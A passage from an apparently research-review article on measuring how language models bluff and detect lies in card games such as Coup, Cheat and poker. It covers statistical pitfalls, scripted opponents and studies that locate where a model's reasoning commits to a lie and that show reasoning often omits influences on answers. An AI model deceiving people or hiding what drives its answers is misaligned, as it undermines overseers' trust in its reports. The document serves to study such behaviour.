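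Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends for yes-or-no results. The Wilson interval is about 58% to 92% for 16 out of 20 and about 57% to 100% for five out of five. A score of 16 out of 20 would be good evidence that the player did better than chance if 40% of the claims were lies, but not if 60% were.

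Imran's 53 games can't have produced many challenges per model. Every challenge makes a player lose a card, the players start with 12 cards in total, and the winner keeps at least one, so a game can have at most 11 challenges. The 53 games therefore had at most 583 challenges, or about 97 per model. If half the games had discussion, that is about 49 per model in each condition. The true numbers must be lower, because players also lose cards to coups and assassinations. Even with 49 challenges, a model that won 34 of them would have a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 80% for its success rate, which is wide enough to cover large differences between models.

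These intervals also assume that challenges are independent, which isn't true within a game. A model may face the same habitual bluffer several times, or make several bad challenges after misreading the log once. The same problem arises in reading tests that ask several questions about one passage, where Bowyer and colleagues find that intervals that ignore the grouping are unreliable and that the standard correction also fails in small samples. They recommend a Bayesian model that allows for differences between groups, which in Coup would be games.

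### Challenges missing from the record

When several models want to challenge the same claim, Imran's program picks one at random and discards the others' attempts. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed to have a Duke in order to take three coins, and Sonnet and Opus both decided to challenge. The program picked Opus. Gemini did have a Duke, so Opus lost a card and the failed challenge counted against its win rate. Sonnet's decision to challenge was also wrong, but it wasn't counted because the program had discarded it.

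Imran assumes that these omissions become trivial in a large enough sample, but recommends that a more thorough analysis include them. More games would average out the randomness in who gets picked, but they wouldn't remove the bias. Suppose a model wants to challenge 20 claims. Ten are blatant lies that one other model also wants to challenge, and the other ten are claims that only this model suspects, of which four are lies. Its true precision is 14 out of 20, or 70%. On average, the program records only five of its challenges to the blatant lies but all ten of the others, which gives 9 out of 15, or 60%.

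The bias reverses if the claims that several models want to challenge are mostly true, as when Sonnet and Opus made the same error. Drawing one challenger also lowers the measured catch rate of every model that wanted to challenge a real lie but wasn't picked. Scoring each model's decision before the program picks a challenger would solve both problems. Imran's example log includes the reasoning of all five opponents, which is what this scoring requires.

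### Checking the models' arithmetic

Only the GPT-5 models seemed to calculate probabilities. Imran did not check whether those probabilities were accurate, but some of the examples are simple enough to check by hand.

In one game, GPT-5 and an opponent each had one card left, and the opponent claimed a Duke. The ten face-up cards were all three Ambassadors, all three Captains, two Contessas and two Assassins. GPT-5 held the last Assassin, so the four cards it had not seen were three Dukes and a Contessa. It put the chance that the opponent had a Duke at 75%, which is correct as a count of unseen cards, and let the claim pass.

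In another, GPT-5 had only a Contessa left and put the chance that an opponent's two cards included an Ambassador at about 37%. That is correct for two cards from a full deck of 15, but GPT-5 had seen at least two cards that were not Ambassadors, its Contessa and the card it had lost. With three Ambassadors among 13 unseen cards, the chance is 1 − (10 × 9) ÷ (13 × 12), or about 42%, and it would be higher if GPT-5 had seen more non-Ambassadors. The error didn't change the decision, because a higher chance of an Ambassador is a stronger reason not to challenge.

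GPT-5 mini handled a similar case correctly. With four cards known, none of them an Ambassador, it calculated a 49.1% chance that an opponent with two cards had one. But it made two mistakes in the game where Sonnet and Opus both challenged Gemini's Duke. It estimated a 27% chance that Gemini had the Duke, overlooking its own Captain; counting that card would have made the chance 30%. It then gave 73% as its chance of losing a challenge, when by its own estimate that was its chance of winning. Because of this second mistake, it decided not to challenge, which was the right choice.

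Sonnet and Opus made a different mistake in that game. They concluded that Gemini probably didn't have a Duke because other players had already shown Dukes. But those players had shuffled the Dukes back into the deck, where Gemini could have drawn one. The program may also have made an error, because its summary of the game lists eight cards in players' hands, four face up and two in the deck, which makes 14 instead of 15.

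Even a correct card count leaves out the evidence from the claim itself, which Bayes' rule takes into account. GPT-5 mini challenged the possible Ambassador partly because it put the chance of a lie at 50.9%. Huynh assumes that players who have the right card are 4.5 times as likely to claim a block against stealing as players who don't, which lowers the chance of a lie to about 19%. The same reasoning makes GPT-5's decision about the Duke look better, because Huynh's ratio of 5.7 for that claim raises the chance that it was true from 75% to 94%.

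### Was the challenge justified when it was made?

A sensible challenge can still fail and lower the player's win rate. CoupVisor offers another way to score challenges, because it uses what the players could know at the time to estimate the chance that a claim is true.

The program starts by giving each of the five roles a 20% chance for every hidden card. When a player claims a role, the program multiplies that role's score for the player by 5.7, or by 4.5 for a block against stealing, which two roles allow. It then multiplies the score by 10 if the player survives a challenge, or by 0.05 if the player loses one. It also lowers the score of any role with copies face up, then rescales the scores so they add up to 100%.

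Those scores apply to single cards, but a player with two cards has two chances of holding a given role. If b is the score for the role and k the number of cards the player has left, the chance of having at least one copy is 1 − (1 − b)ᵏ. The program combines this with a plain card count:

chance the claim is true = 0.7 × card count + 0.3 × (1 − (1 − b)ᵏ)

CoupVisor advises a challenge if the estimated chance that the claim is true falls below a threshold. For most claims the threshold is 25%, the same as in the earlier four-player Cheat example, where a wrong challenge lost three times what a correct one gained. The threshold is 20% for blocks against stealing and 35% for assassinations, and it rises when few players remain or an opponent has enough coins for a coup. For GPT-5 mini's Ambassador challenge, the threshold would have been about 26%, since the opponent had eight coins. GPT-5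 mini put the chance that the claim was true at 49%, so by this standard it should have let the claim pass.

CoupVisor needs several corrections before it can serve as a yardstick. Its card count always assumes that the player's cards came from a pool of 15, the same simplification GPT-5 made with the Ambassador. In GPT-5's late game, the program would calculate the chance of a Duke as 3 out of 15, or 20%, instead of 3 out of 4. Even if b were 100%, the formula could not put the chance above 44%. The program also relies on the public record, so it ignores the challenger's own hand. Its tenfold increase after a successful defence suits Huynh's simulator, where players keep a card after proving they have it, but not Imran's games, where they shuffled it back.

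CoupVisor could tell lies from truths but challenged far too readily, so its accuracy understates its ability to detect lies. Its advice was right 57% of the time, while never challenging would have been right 82% of the time, because most of the claims were true. If 18% of Huynh's 2,670 claims were lies, there were about 480 lies. Combined with the error counts given earlier, 96 missed lies and 942 wrong challenges, that implies a catch rate of about 80%, a false-alarm rate of about 43%, a J of about 37 points and a precision of about 29%. These figures are approximate, because the error counts imply an accuracy of 61%, not 57%.

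Huynh ran these tests with earlier settings, so the current version may do better or worse. To use it on language models, researchers would need to fix the card count, add the challenger's own cards and replace the assumed bluffing rates with rates from the models' own games. They could then check whether the odds favoured each challenge, and credit a model for a good decision that turned out badly.

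## Cheat against scripted opponents

Huynh had to assume how often players bluff to judge whether a Coup challenge was sensible. Researchers can avoid that guess by writing a scripted opponent, a program that follows fixed rules. Anyone who reads the rules can work out when it will lie.

### Şalk's experiment

For a master's thesis at Istanbul Technical University, Şalk compared GPT-4o with four programs at Cheat. The game was the simplified three-player version described earlier, in which everybody calls the same rank.

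The random player chose its moves without regard to the state of the game. The rule-based player used the size of the pile and the probability that an opponent held matching cards. The Bayesian player started from records of past games and shifted towards what had worked. The reinforcement-learning player learned by trial and error, with rewards for successful bluffs, successful challenges and wins. Şalk trained it against the simpler programs and, separately, against copies of itself.

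Şalk wanted to know whether GPT-4o could reason from its prompt well enough to make up for having no training in the game. Şalk compared the players on how often their bluffs and challenges succeeded, how consistent they were and how often they won. The thesis's abstract doesn't include any of these figures or identify which player did best.

Challenge success rates in this game are easy to misread because the rules force players to lie so often. An average hand has two cards of the called rank and six others. A player who put down those eight cards one at a time would lie on six turns. Random challenges would then succeed about 75% of the time, so a model that won 70% of its challenges would be doing slightly worse than chance. The random player's results can be used to check this estimate, because the share of challenges it wins is roughly the base rate of lies it faced.

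Şalk also limited GPT-4o's opponents to a selected pool of programs with varied but stable behaviour, because unpredictable opponents would have made its results too erratic. This gives steadier results from fewer games, but they describe only GPT-4o's play against predictable opponents. Such opponents are easier to learn, and GPT-4o's prompt included the players' past behaviour. If the other players faced the full range of opponents, they also faced a different base rate of lies, which would make the comparison unfair. Running more games would have reduced the noise without these drawbacks.

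GPT-4o is also an old model, released in May 2024. Newer models seem much better at exploiting opponents with fixed habits. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues had models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs with learnable patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did. In a similar 2024 experiment that they cite, GPT-3.5 did no better than random play and GPT-4 did worse than people. Few researchers besides Şalk seem to have tested language models against scripts in Cheat, so it is hard to say how much newer models have improved at that game.

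### What a deterministic opponent fixes

A deterministic opponent always makes the same move in the same situation. Researchers can therefore calculate the base rate of lies in advance, at least for the opening claim. In a four-player game with 13 cards each, a script that lies only when it lacks the required rank lies in 30% of its opening claims.

Later in the game, how often the script lies also depends on the other players. When a model catches it lying, the script picks up the pile, and with more cards it can tell the truth more often. Against a model that rarely catches it, the script has to lie more because its hand shrinks. Two models can therefore face different base rates against the same script, so researchers still need to count the lies in the log.

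The script also lets anyone who knows its rules list the hands that lead to a given claim. From a person or a language model, the same claim could be honest, a bluff or the result of a misread card.

Scripted opponents also make tests easier to repeat. Researchers can give two models the same cards and the same opening claim, or change one card in a model's hand and see whether its decision changes. The model's moves can still vary between runs because language models usually pick their words partly at random, and one different move changes the rest of the game. To reduce this problem, researchers can stop the game at a particular claim and ask the model for its decision many times.

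Some scripts use chance, including Şalk's random player and a few of Wang and colleagues' programs that follow their pattern only 90% of the time. Such a script fixes the base rate only on average, and a listener who knows its rules may still be unsure what a claim means. Researchers can replay its moves if they save the random numbers it used, but the model can't predict those moves with certainty, which makes the test more like a game against a person.

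### Two kings against a script

In the earlier four-player example, each player has 13 cards and an opponent opens by calling kings. Suppose the opponent is a script. If it has any kings, it plays all of them and calls the true number. If it has none, it is forced to lie, so it plays one other card and calls one king.

A language model holds two kings when the script makes its claim. As before, the other two kings are equally likely to be in any of 741 pairs of places.

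| Kings in the script's hand | Pairs of places | What it claims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 78 | Two kings | True |
| One | 338 | One king | True |
| None | 325 | One king | Lie |

The script has only a 10.5% chance of holding two kings, but its claim of two kings is always true, so b in the Bayes formula is zero for that claim. It claims one king in 663 of the 741 cases, and 325 of those claims (49%) are lies.

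A model that judges claims only by how rare the cards are challenges "two kings" because the script was unlikely to hold two, and it loses every time. It also accepts "one king" because the script had a 56% chance of holding at least one, so it misses every lie.

The second script differs from the first only when it has no kings. It then plays two other cards and claims two kings. It lies in the same deals as the first script, so the base rate is still 44%. But a claim of one king is now always true, and 325 of the 403 claims of two kings (81%) are lies. The model that judges claims by their rarity now looks excellent, although it plays the same way as before.

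| What the model challenges | False-alarm rate (both scripts) | Precision, first script | Catch rate, first script | Precision, second script | Catch rate, second script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only "two kings" | 19% | 0% | 0% | 81% | 100% |
| Only "one king" | 81% | 49% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 100% | 44% | 100% | 44% | 100% |

A researcher who used only one of these scripts could badly misjudge the model. Using both would show whether the model adapts to its opponent. A model that adapts should learn to distrust "one king" from the first script and "two kings" from the second, even when it holds the same cards.

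High scores aren't always a sign of good play, either. Against the first script, a model with two kings can't tell a true claim of one king from a false one, even if it knows the rules perfectly. The chance of a lie is 49%, slightly too low to justify a challenge even when a right challenge gains as much as a wrong one loses. The chance is 31% with no kings, 38% with one, 67% with three and 100% with all four. If a challenge is worth making only above 75%, as in the earlier four-player example, the model should challenge only with all four kings. Its catch rate on these opening claims would then be close to zero even though it was playing correctly.

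### When the script makes the test too easy

If a script always lies, every challenge succeeds, so a model that challenges at random has 100% precision, the same as a perfect lie detector. Any model that challenges a script that never lies has a precision of zero, because every challenge fails. A script that never lies is impossible under Pagat's rules but possible under Merrill and Srivastava's, which let players put down zero cards.

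Combining the two scripts only partly solves the problem. If researchers calculate J from the catch rate against the liar and the false-alarm rate against the honest script, a random challenger would score zero. But a model that works out which script it is facing could challenge every claim from the liar and none from the honest script. It would score the maximum 100 points without comparing any claim with its cards. Researchers can prevent this by having one script mix true and false claims.

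Mixed claims can still follow a pattern that a model learns. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the stronger models got close to the best possible win rate sooner than people did, although people eventually reached a similar level. The models were predicting moves from earlier moves, not reading the programs' intentions, since the programs had none. Against the most complex program, every model did about as badly as random play. The open-weight model GPT OSS 120B got worse as games went on, perhaps because it couldn't use the longer record.

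Learning a script is harder in Cheat than in rock-paper-scissors, where both players see every move. In Cheat, players usually don't learn whether an unchallenged claim was true, so a model may have to lose challenges to find out that a script's claims of two kings are always true. If half of those claims were lies, five true ones in a row would happen only about 3% of the time. Five failed challenges would be fairly strong evidence that the script is honest about them, but the model would have to pick up the pile after each one.

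Learning an opponent's habits is a useful skill that good human players have, but it doesn't show that a model could catch a different liar. To test for this, researchers could compare a model's first few decisions with its later ones against the same script, then switch to a new script without warning. A model that had only learned the old script's habits would do worse after the switch. Researchers also need to decide what to tell the model. In the human experiment that Wang and colleagues copied, the players knew that each program's strategy was fixed, which is a strong hint to look for a pattern.

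### Simple programs as a baseline

A script can also play in the model's place. If a script with a few simple rules gets the same challenge win rate as a language model, the model's rate is weak evidence of sophisticated lie detection.

*"Bluff" with AI* (Philip, 2017) provides such figures from before researchers used language models in these games. Philip wrote four programs to play four-player Cheat with a full pack. The No-Bluff AI put down the right cards when it had them and never challenged anyone. The Smart AI also played honestly when it could, but the more cards of the called rank it held, the more likely it was to challenge. The Reinforcement Learning AI learned which cards to play from practice games. The Anxious AI challenged anyone who had fewer than three cards left. The table combines challenge counts from 1,200 games with win counts from another 7,200.

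| Program | Right challenges | Wrong challenges | Precision | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-Bluff AI | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 36% |
| Smart AI | 2,114 | 1,251 | 63% | 32% |
| Reinforcement Learning AI | 2,988 | 1,310 | 70% | 31% |
| Anxious AI | 9,508 | 3,163 | 75% | 0.4% |

The Anxious AI had the best precision and by far the worst results. Its extra rule depends only on how many cards the opponent has, not on the claim. Its challenges are often correct because a player with few cards usually lacks the required rank. Two cards drawn at random from a full pack include a given rank only 15% of the time. A language model with 75% precision in this game would therefore have only matched a program that mostly follows one crude rule. Philip doesn't report how many lies went unchallenged, so the catch rates and the base rate of lying are unknown.

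Philip concludes that playing truthfully was the best strategy. But the Smart AI and the Anxious AI also played the right cards whenever they had them, so honesty can't explain much of the difference. The No-Bluff AI may have won most because it never picked up the pile for a wrong challenge.

A player's seat also affects how often it wins. The No-Bluff AI won 47% of its games when it went first and 32% when it didn't. Four copies of it won between 44% of games in the first seat and 14% in the last. Researchers who test a language model should therefore rotate the seats, as Philip did in the 7,200 games.

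Philip's results also show that using scripted players doesn't guarantee repeatable results. With the four programs in the same order, the Anxious AI won 4 of 300 games in one experiment and 44 of 300 in another. That difference is much too large to be due to chance, so the program or its settings had probably changed.

### Code agents in Cattle Trade

In *Cattle Trade*, Müller and Müller (2026) compared seven language models with three deterministic programs, which they call code agents, in 242 games based on the card game Kuhhandel. Four players collect sets of animals through auctions and trades. In a trade, one player offers money cards face down for another player's animal. The other player can accept without looking or make a hidden counteroffer, in which case the larger sum wins. Some money cards are worth nothing, so an offer of three cards might be worth 150 coins or zero.

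Müller and Müller count an offer of only zeros as a bluff. Players don't say what an offer is worth, so such a bluff isn't a false claim, and its frequency isn't comparable with a lie rate in Cheat. The code agents still show what simple rules can do in a game with bluffing.

TrackerAgent keeps track of the cards and estimates how much money each opponent has. It ranked above six of the seven models, behind only Gemini 3 Flash. SetRaceAgent, which concentrates on completing sets, ranked above five of the models. EconomyAgent, which limits its spending, came eighth out of the ten players. None of the three bid more money than it had, a mistake that six of the models made at least occasionally.

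TrackerAgent never accepted a hidden offer. Since any counteroffer above zero beats a bluff, nobody could fool it as long as it had some money. This is similar to challenging every claim in Cheat. If researchers scored players on how many bluffs they resisted, TrackerAgent would do very well without being able to tell a bluff from a real offer. The models accepted between 26% and 51% of hidden offers, but it is hard to judge their detection from those figures without knowing which offers were bluffs.

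Among the models, the two highest-ranked bluffed least, in 7% and 9% of their offers, while the lowest-ranked bluffed most, in 26%. An earlier workshop version of *Cattle Trade*, with six models and 33 games, likewise found that pure bluffing strategies did poorly. But TrackerAgent, a code agent, bluffed in 27% of its offers and came second, so when and against whom a player bluffs probably matters more than how often. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, offered zeros to opponents who had run out of money and large sums to those who could outbid it.

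In 168 of the games, one language model played against three code agents, so an equal share of wins would be 25%. Gemini 3 Flash won 68% of its games and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite won 50%. DeepSeek v3.2, GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite each won between 0% and 14%.

The models' results depended on which code agents they played. Tables with two TrackerAgents were the hardest, and only Gemini 3 Flash still won most of its games there. Tables with two EconomyAgents were the easiest. Şalk's filtering could have had a similar effect, so a win rate against scripts means little without a list of the scripts.

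Müller and Müller tested cheaper models at a low reasoning setting, so the results may not apply to the strongest models. The code agents received exact data and did exact arithmetic, while the models had to read a description of the game and keep track of it in text. Some of the gap may therefore come from errors in tracking the game rather than poor strategy.

*Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) found a similar gap in Secret Hitler, where a hidden team of fascists tries to pass as liberals. Rule-based programs matched expert human players' votes 86.7% of the time, compared with 59.7% for Llama 3.1 70B, another model from 2024. Agreeing with experts isn't the same as catching lies, but the result suggests that a model can talk fluently about a game and still make worse decisions than a rule-based program.

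### Scripts or other language models?

Replacing one of the six language models in Imran's Coup games would have changed the base rate of lies that the other five faced. Ranking language models by their games against one another has a similar problem, because the ranking depends on which models take part, and companies keep replacing their models. *BotzoneBench* (2026) therefore tests models against programs of known skill in eight games, including chess, mahjong and Texas Hold'em. A program can stay the same for years, so researchers can compare a model from 2024 with one from 2026 even if the two never play each other.

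The drawback of scripts is that somebody has to think of their lies in advance. A script that lies only when the rules force it to would never time a lie the way Gemini 2.5 Pro did in Coup, when it bluffed an attacker who couldn't risk a wrong challenge. Language models can also change their approach when they get caught. Researchers sometimes prompt a model to have a reckless or cautious personality, but it may not follow the prompt consistently, so they still have to measure its lie rate from the log.

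Researchers could combine the two approaches by recording claims from games among language models and showing the same positions to every model they test. Every model would then face the same lies, all made up by language models during play. The recorded players couldn't react to a challenge, though, so this would test single decisions rather than whole games.

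## Two-player Bluff: when a false claim counts as a lie

Merrill and Srivastava also gave models fixed positions, but they studied the player making the claim instead of the player hearing it. They wanted to find the point in a model's written reasoning where it settles on a lie. Their two-player version of Cheat, which they call Bluff, is one of five settings they built where a model can gain by lying. The others include selling a used car with hidden defects and negotiating a job offer. They did not ask the model to lie in any of the prompts, though the rules in the Bluff prompt explain which plays count as lying.

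### A turn of Bluff

On each turn, one player either puts down cards and claims they are all of the required rank, or puts down none. The opponent then challenges or passes. The play is a lie if at least one card is of another rank.

A play of no cards always counts as honest, because a claim to have put down zero fives can't be false. Challenging such a play is pointless, but in Merrill and Srivastava's example, one player did so and had to pick up two cards.

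Counting empty plays, in which a player puts down no cards, can distort both false-alarm rates and lie rates. Suppose a player hears 60 true claims, 30 of them about empty plays, and wrongly challenges 10 of the other 30. Its false-alarm rate is 17% if researchers count all 60 claims, but 33% if they count only the 30 that could have been lies. Similarly, a player that lies on 20 of 100 turns and puts down no cards on 50 has a lie rate of 20% across all turns, but 40% across the turns when it plays cards.

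In the printed example, the two hands and the pile add up to only 13 cards, so most of the pack seems to be out of play. The listener can therefore rarely prove a lie, because it can't work out the opponent's hand as it could if the two players had split the whole pack.

### Lies that the rules force

Under Pagat's rules, even the most truthful player in a four-player game has to lie on about 30% of opening turns. Forced lies become more common as hands shrink, because five random cards lack a given rank 66% of the time and a single card lacks it 92% of the time. A player who is about to win therefore has to lie on most turns, while one who has just picked up a large pile rarely has to.

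Researchers can remove forced lies by counting only the turns on which the player had a truthful move:

optional lie rate = lies told when a truthful move existed ÷ claims made when a truthful move existed

This can reverse a comparison between two models, as in this made-up example with 100 turns each.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Turns without a truthful move (all lies) | 40 | 10 |
| Turns with a truthful move | 60 | 90 |
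| Lies on turns with a truthful move | 10 | 25 |
| Lie rate | 50% | 35% |
| Optional lie rate | 17% | 28% |

Model A lies more often overall, but Model B lies more often when it has a choice. To calculate this optional rate in Cheat, the game program only has to check whether the player's hand included a card of the required rank.

In Merrill and Srivastava's game, players can always put down nothing, so every lie is optional and the two rates are the same. Being honest still sets a player back more on some turns than on others. When the turn calls for fives, a player with two fives can honestly get rid of both, while a player with none can stay honest only by getting rid of nothing.

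The model in the printed example has no fives to play and the pile is empty, so if the opponent challenged a bluff, the model would only take back the cards it had just put down. Lying here is just good play. Researchers could report lie rates separately for turns with and without a matching card, and for large and small piles, to show whether a model also lies when it has little to gain or much to lose.

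### Finding the sentence where a model commits

Merrill and Srivastava tested four fairly small open-weight models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Three were versions of Qwen and Llama, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1. The fourth was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

The researchers gave a model each position several times. When it played honestly in some attempts and lied in others, they kept one honest play and one lie. This gave them about 2,500 of each per model in Bluff.

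They then cut the reasoning off after a given sentence, had the model continue it 50 times, and counted how many continuations ended in a lie. If 20% did so after sentence 30 and 70% after sentence 31, sentence 31 made the model much more likely to lie. They call a rise of more than 30 percentage points from one sentence to the next a deceptive commitment juncture, and a fall of more than 30 points an honest one. With 50 continuations per sentence, 30 points is about three standard errors, so few of these changes should be due to chance.

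Testing every sentence would have taken too much computing, so Merrill and Srivastava tested about 15 sentences per piece of reasoning. They first searched for the earliest point at which a lie became more likely than not, then ran eight more checks where the lying rate was changing fastest. In one Bluff example, the model had been weighing tactics, and the lying rate jumped at a sentence that began "Putting it all together, I think the best course of action is".

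The table gives the results for Bluff.

| Model | Average sentences of reasoning | Lies with a deceptive juncture | Average position of that juncture | Honest plays with an honest juncture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 73 | 44% | 67% of the way through | 19% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 107 | 39% | 73% | 13% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 85 | 26% | 63% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 44 | 39% | 55% | 49% |

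Most lies had no juncture. When there was one, it usually came in the second half of the reasoning. In some of the lies without a juncture, the model may have drifted towards lying over several sentences, and in others it may have been likely to lie from the start. If 80% of continuations already end in a lie, the rate can't rise by the 30 points that a juncture requires.

To check the method, Merrill and Srivastava compared estimates from 50 continuations with estimates from 100, using 100 short Bluff examples from the 7-billion-parameter model. The smaller sample located 94% of the large jumps to within one sentence, though this slightly overstates the agreement because the 50 continuations came from the same 100. As a second check, they showed people excerpts from reasoning that ended in deception, drawn from all five settings. The majority of readers predicted deception in 26% of cases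 when the excerpt stopped just before the juncture and in 79% when it included the juncture.

They also looked for the parts of each model involved in lying. They picked out a small set of attention heads, which control which earlier words a model draws on, and replaced their activity during the lying sentence with activity from an honest continuation. In Bluff, this cut the average probability of each word in the lying sentence by 46% to 75%, compared with 3% to 28% for randomly chosen heads. Part of the effect probably came from disrupting the model in general, since activity copied from unrelated lies also cut the probability by 33% to 67%. A model that becomes less likely to write one particular sentence could also lie in other words. In a more direct test on the 7-billion-parameter model, with ten unfinished pieces of reasoning from each setting, lying fell from 63% to 52% on average.

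None of these figures is a lie rate, because Merrill and Srivastava chose the examples so that half are lies and left out positions from which a model always lied or never did. Estimating a lie rate would require all the plays from before that selection. Merrill and Srivastava also don't report how often the listener's challenges were right, so their results don't measure how well the players detect lies.

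### Lies and mistakes

The game program also records a lie when a model meant to play honestly but put down the wrong card. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, distinguishes dishonesty, where a system states something it believes is false, from incompetence, where it states a falsehood it believes is true. It adds that honesty has no workable definition when researchers can't tell what the system believes.

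In Bluff, models name cards by their position in the hand, which makes mistakes easy. Suppose a model holds two fours, a seven, a nine and an eleven, in that order, and has to call fours. If it counts positions from one, it asks for cards 1 and 2, but if the program counts from zero, the program plays a four and the seven and records a lie.

Merrill and Srivastava's selection could make such mistakes more common in their data. If a model always intends to be honest but picks a wrong card in 5% of its attempts, it has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 attempts from the same position. The researchers would then keep that mistake as their example of a lie.

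Their method can expose some of these cases. If the model makes a mistake only when it writes its answer, the share of continuations that end in a lie should stay near 5% until the end. But if it miscounts its cards midway through the reasoning, the rate may jump at that sentence, as it would if the model had decided to lie, so somebody would have to read the sentence to tell the difference.

Better prompts would prevent some mistakes. Researchers could let models name the cards they want to play, and ask them beforehand which cards match the rank. They could also tell models to play only truthfully and count the false plays that remain. If 4% of plays were still false, a lie rate of 20% in the normal game would probably include a few percentage points of mistakes. A mistake can also make an intended lie true, since a model that claims a five and means to play a seven might play a five by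 accident.

### What written reasoning shows about intent

If a model writes that it has no fives and will play the seven anyway, it knows that its claim to be playing a five is false. Smith and colleagues consider such cases generally unambiguous when the model states its intention to deceive, but they warn that researchers who rely on written reasoning will label every unstated deception as honest. Today's models usually have to write out a complicated deception to carry it out, so the absence of a written plan is some evidence of honesty. This evidence is weaker in Bluff because lying takes no more planning than picking a card.

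Models often don't mention what influenced their answers. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a user's suggested answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint between 40% and 90% of the time, depending on the model. These rates depend partly on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. In earlier work by Young, three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 13 percentage points apart.

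In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of exam hints in about 87% of the text that models wrote while thinking, but in only 29% of their final answers. Researchers who ask a model to explain its move in a sentence or two alongside the move may therefore miss much of its reasoning. This result may not carry over to card games, though, because a model has little reason to hide a bluff that the rules allow.

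Merrill and Srivastava compare continuations from the same point in a model's text, so they don't need the model to describe its own motives. Each next word depends on the text so far, so if some continuations lead to honest plays and others to lies, the text up to that point hasn't determined whether the model will lie. This shows when the choice became likely, but not why, and Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that their labels do not track intent. Searching for suspicious words wouldn't work either. When they trained a program on the wording of reasoning from four of their settings, it predicted deceptive junctures in the fifth about as well as chance.

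Researchers could also alter the model's reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes inserting errors into a model's reasoning to see whether they affect what follows. In Bluff, researchers could insert a false statement that the model has two fives. If it then put down two other cards as fives, they would know that a misread hand can produce what looks like a lie. They could also tell the model that its opponent challenges every claim. A model that bluffs because it expects to get away with it should then stop bluffing.

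### Poker: bluffing without a claim

A poker player makes no statement about their cards by betting. The traditional definition of lying in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires a statement, so a poker bluff is not a lie under that definition. A program also can't check whether a bet is true, so researchers have to define a bluff some other way.

In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) had seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4, play 1,000 hands of Texas Hold'em. Each player has two private cards, and all players share up to five face-up cards. The dealer reveals three of these on the flop, then one on the turn and one on the river. At each decision, the program estimates the player's equity, or chance of winning, by dealing the remaining cards at random 1,000 times. Any bet, raise or all-in after the flop with equity below 35% counts as a bluff attempt.

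A language model then judges whether the bluff was intentional. It uses the cards, the equity and the short explanation the player gave with its move to decide whether the player showed awareness that its hand was weak. The final bluffing score combines this judgment with three other measures. Grok 4 had the highest score, 0.83.

| Part of the score | Weight | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bluff attempts after which every opponent folded | 40% | 4 of 6 |
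| Share that the judge considered intentional | 25% | 6 of 6 |
| Share made when the face-up cards suited a bluff | 20% | 5 of 6 |
| Half the rate of calls with weak hands, divided by the rate of bluffs | 15% | 0.955 |

Six attempts are very few; Singla and colleagues require 20 for full confidence. The 95% Wilson interval for four successes out of six is 30% to 90%, and one more failure would have lowered Grok's score to 0.76.

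The formula is also odd. The first part counts every successful attempt, even those the judge considered accidental. The last part goes down as a model bluffs more, so a model that never bluffs can get full marks for that part and a bluffing score of 0.15.

The 35% threshold causes further problems. A player with four cards of one suit after the flop has about a 35% chance of completing a flush, and the random dealing adds an error of about 1.5 points, so a bet with such a hand may or may not count as a bluff. The number of opponents also matters, because an average hand wins half the time against one opponent but only a third of the time against two. A bet with an average hand can therefore count as a bluff in a three-player pot.

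Singla and colleagues also don't specify which cards the program assumes the opponents have, and this matters. If the program uses their real cards, a player who confidently bets two kings against two aces will usually count as bluffing. The judge might correctly classify this as unintentional, but the attempt would still affect the rest of the score.

One hand that Singla and colleagues present as a bluff shows how far a player's beliefs can differ from the cards. Grok had an ace and an eight, which matched nothing on the table. It described its hand as "air", poker slang for worthless, and bet twice until DeepSeek folded. But DeepSeek had only a king and a jack, so Grok was ahead, with about a 74% chance of winning on the flop and 86% on the turn. Grok thought it was bluffing, but the hand doesn't count as a bluff when the 35% rule is applied to the real cards.

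The judge looks for awareness of weakness in the player's explanation, which is not the same as intent to deceive. A player can know that its hand is weak and bet in the hope of improving it, without much expectation that anyone will fold. A player can also bluff and not mention its weak hand in an explanation of two or three sentences. The judge's prompt also defines equity below 35% as weak, which may make the judge more likely to find awareness of weakness in an ambiguous explanation.

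Singla and colleagues write that the bluffing judge comes from a model family that isn't competing, but the judge they name is GPT-5.4 mini, and GPT-5.4 is one of the players. They cite evidence that models favour text from their own family, so the judge may have treated GPT-5.4's bluffs more generously.

Even the researchers can misread a hand. In one example, Kimi K2 had the queen and jack of hearts, and the face-up cards included three more hearts. Kimi said that it had a flush, then bet. Singla and colleagues call this a hallucination and say that Kimi was one heart short, but the cards they list do make a flush. Unless they misprinted a card, Kimi was right. It was also right that an opponent might hold the ace or king of hearts. The researchers count this concern as another hallucination because neither card was in Kimi's hand or on the table.

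A definition based on what the player believes would avoid some of these problems. Researchers could ask each model to estimate its chance of winning before it moves, and count a bet as a bluff attempt if that estimate is low. Singla and colleagues already extract such estimates from the models' explanations, when the explanations include them, and score their accuracy. Under this definition, Grok's bet with an ace and an eight would probably count as a bluff, and a confident bet with two kings would not, whatever the opponent held.

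## Liar's Bar: how rewards and penalties shape accusations

A player's beliefs matter for accusations as well as bluffs, but a player can suspect a lie and still be right not to challenge it. How strong the suspicion must be to justify a challenge depends on what a correct challenge gains and what a wrong one loses. This is easiest to work out in Liar's Bar, because researchers have run a version that assigns points to good and bad challenges.

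### The card game

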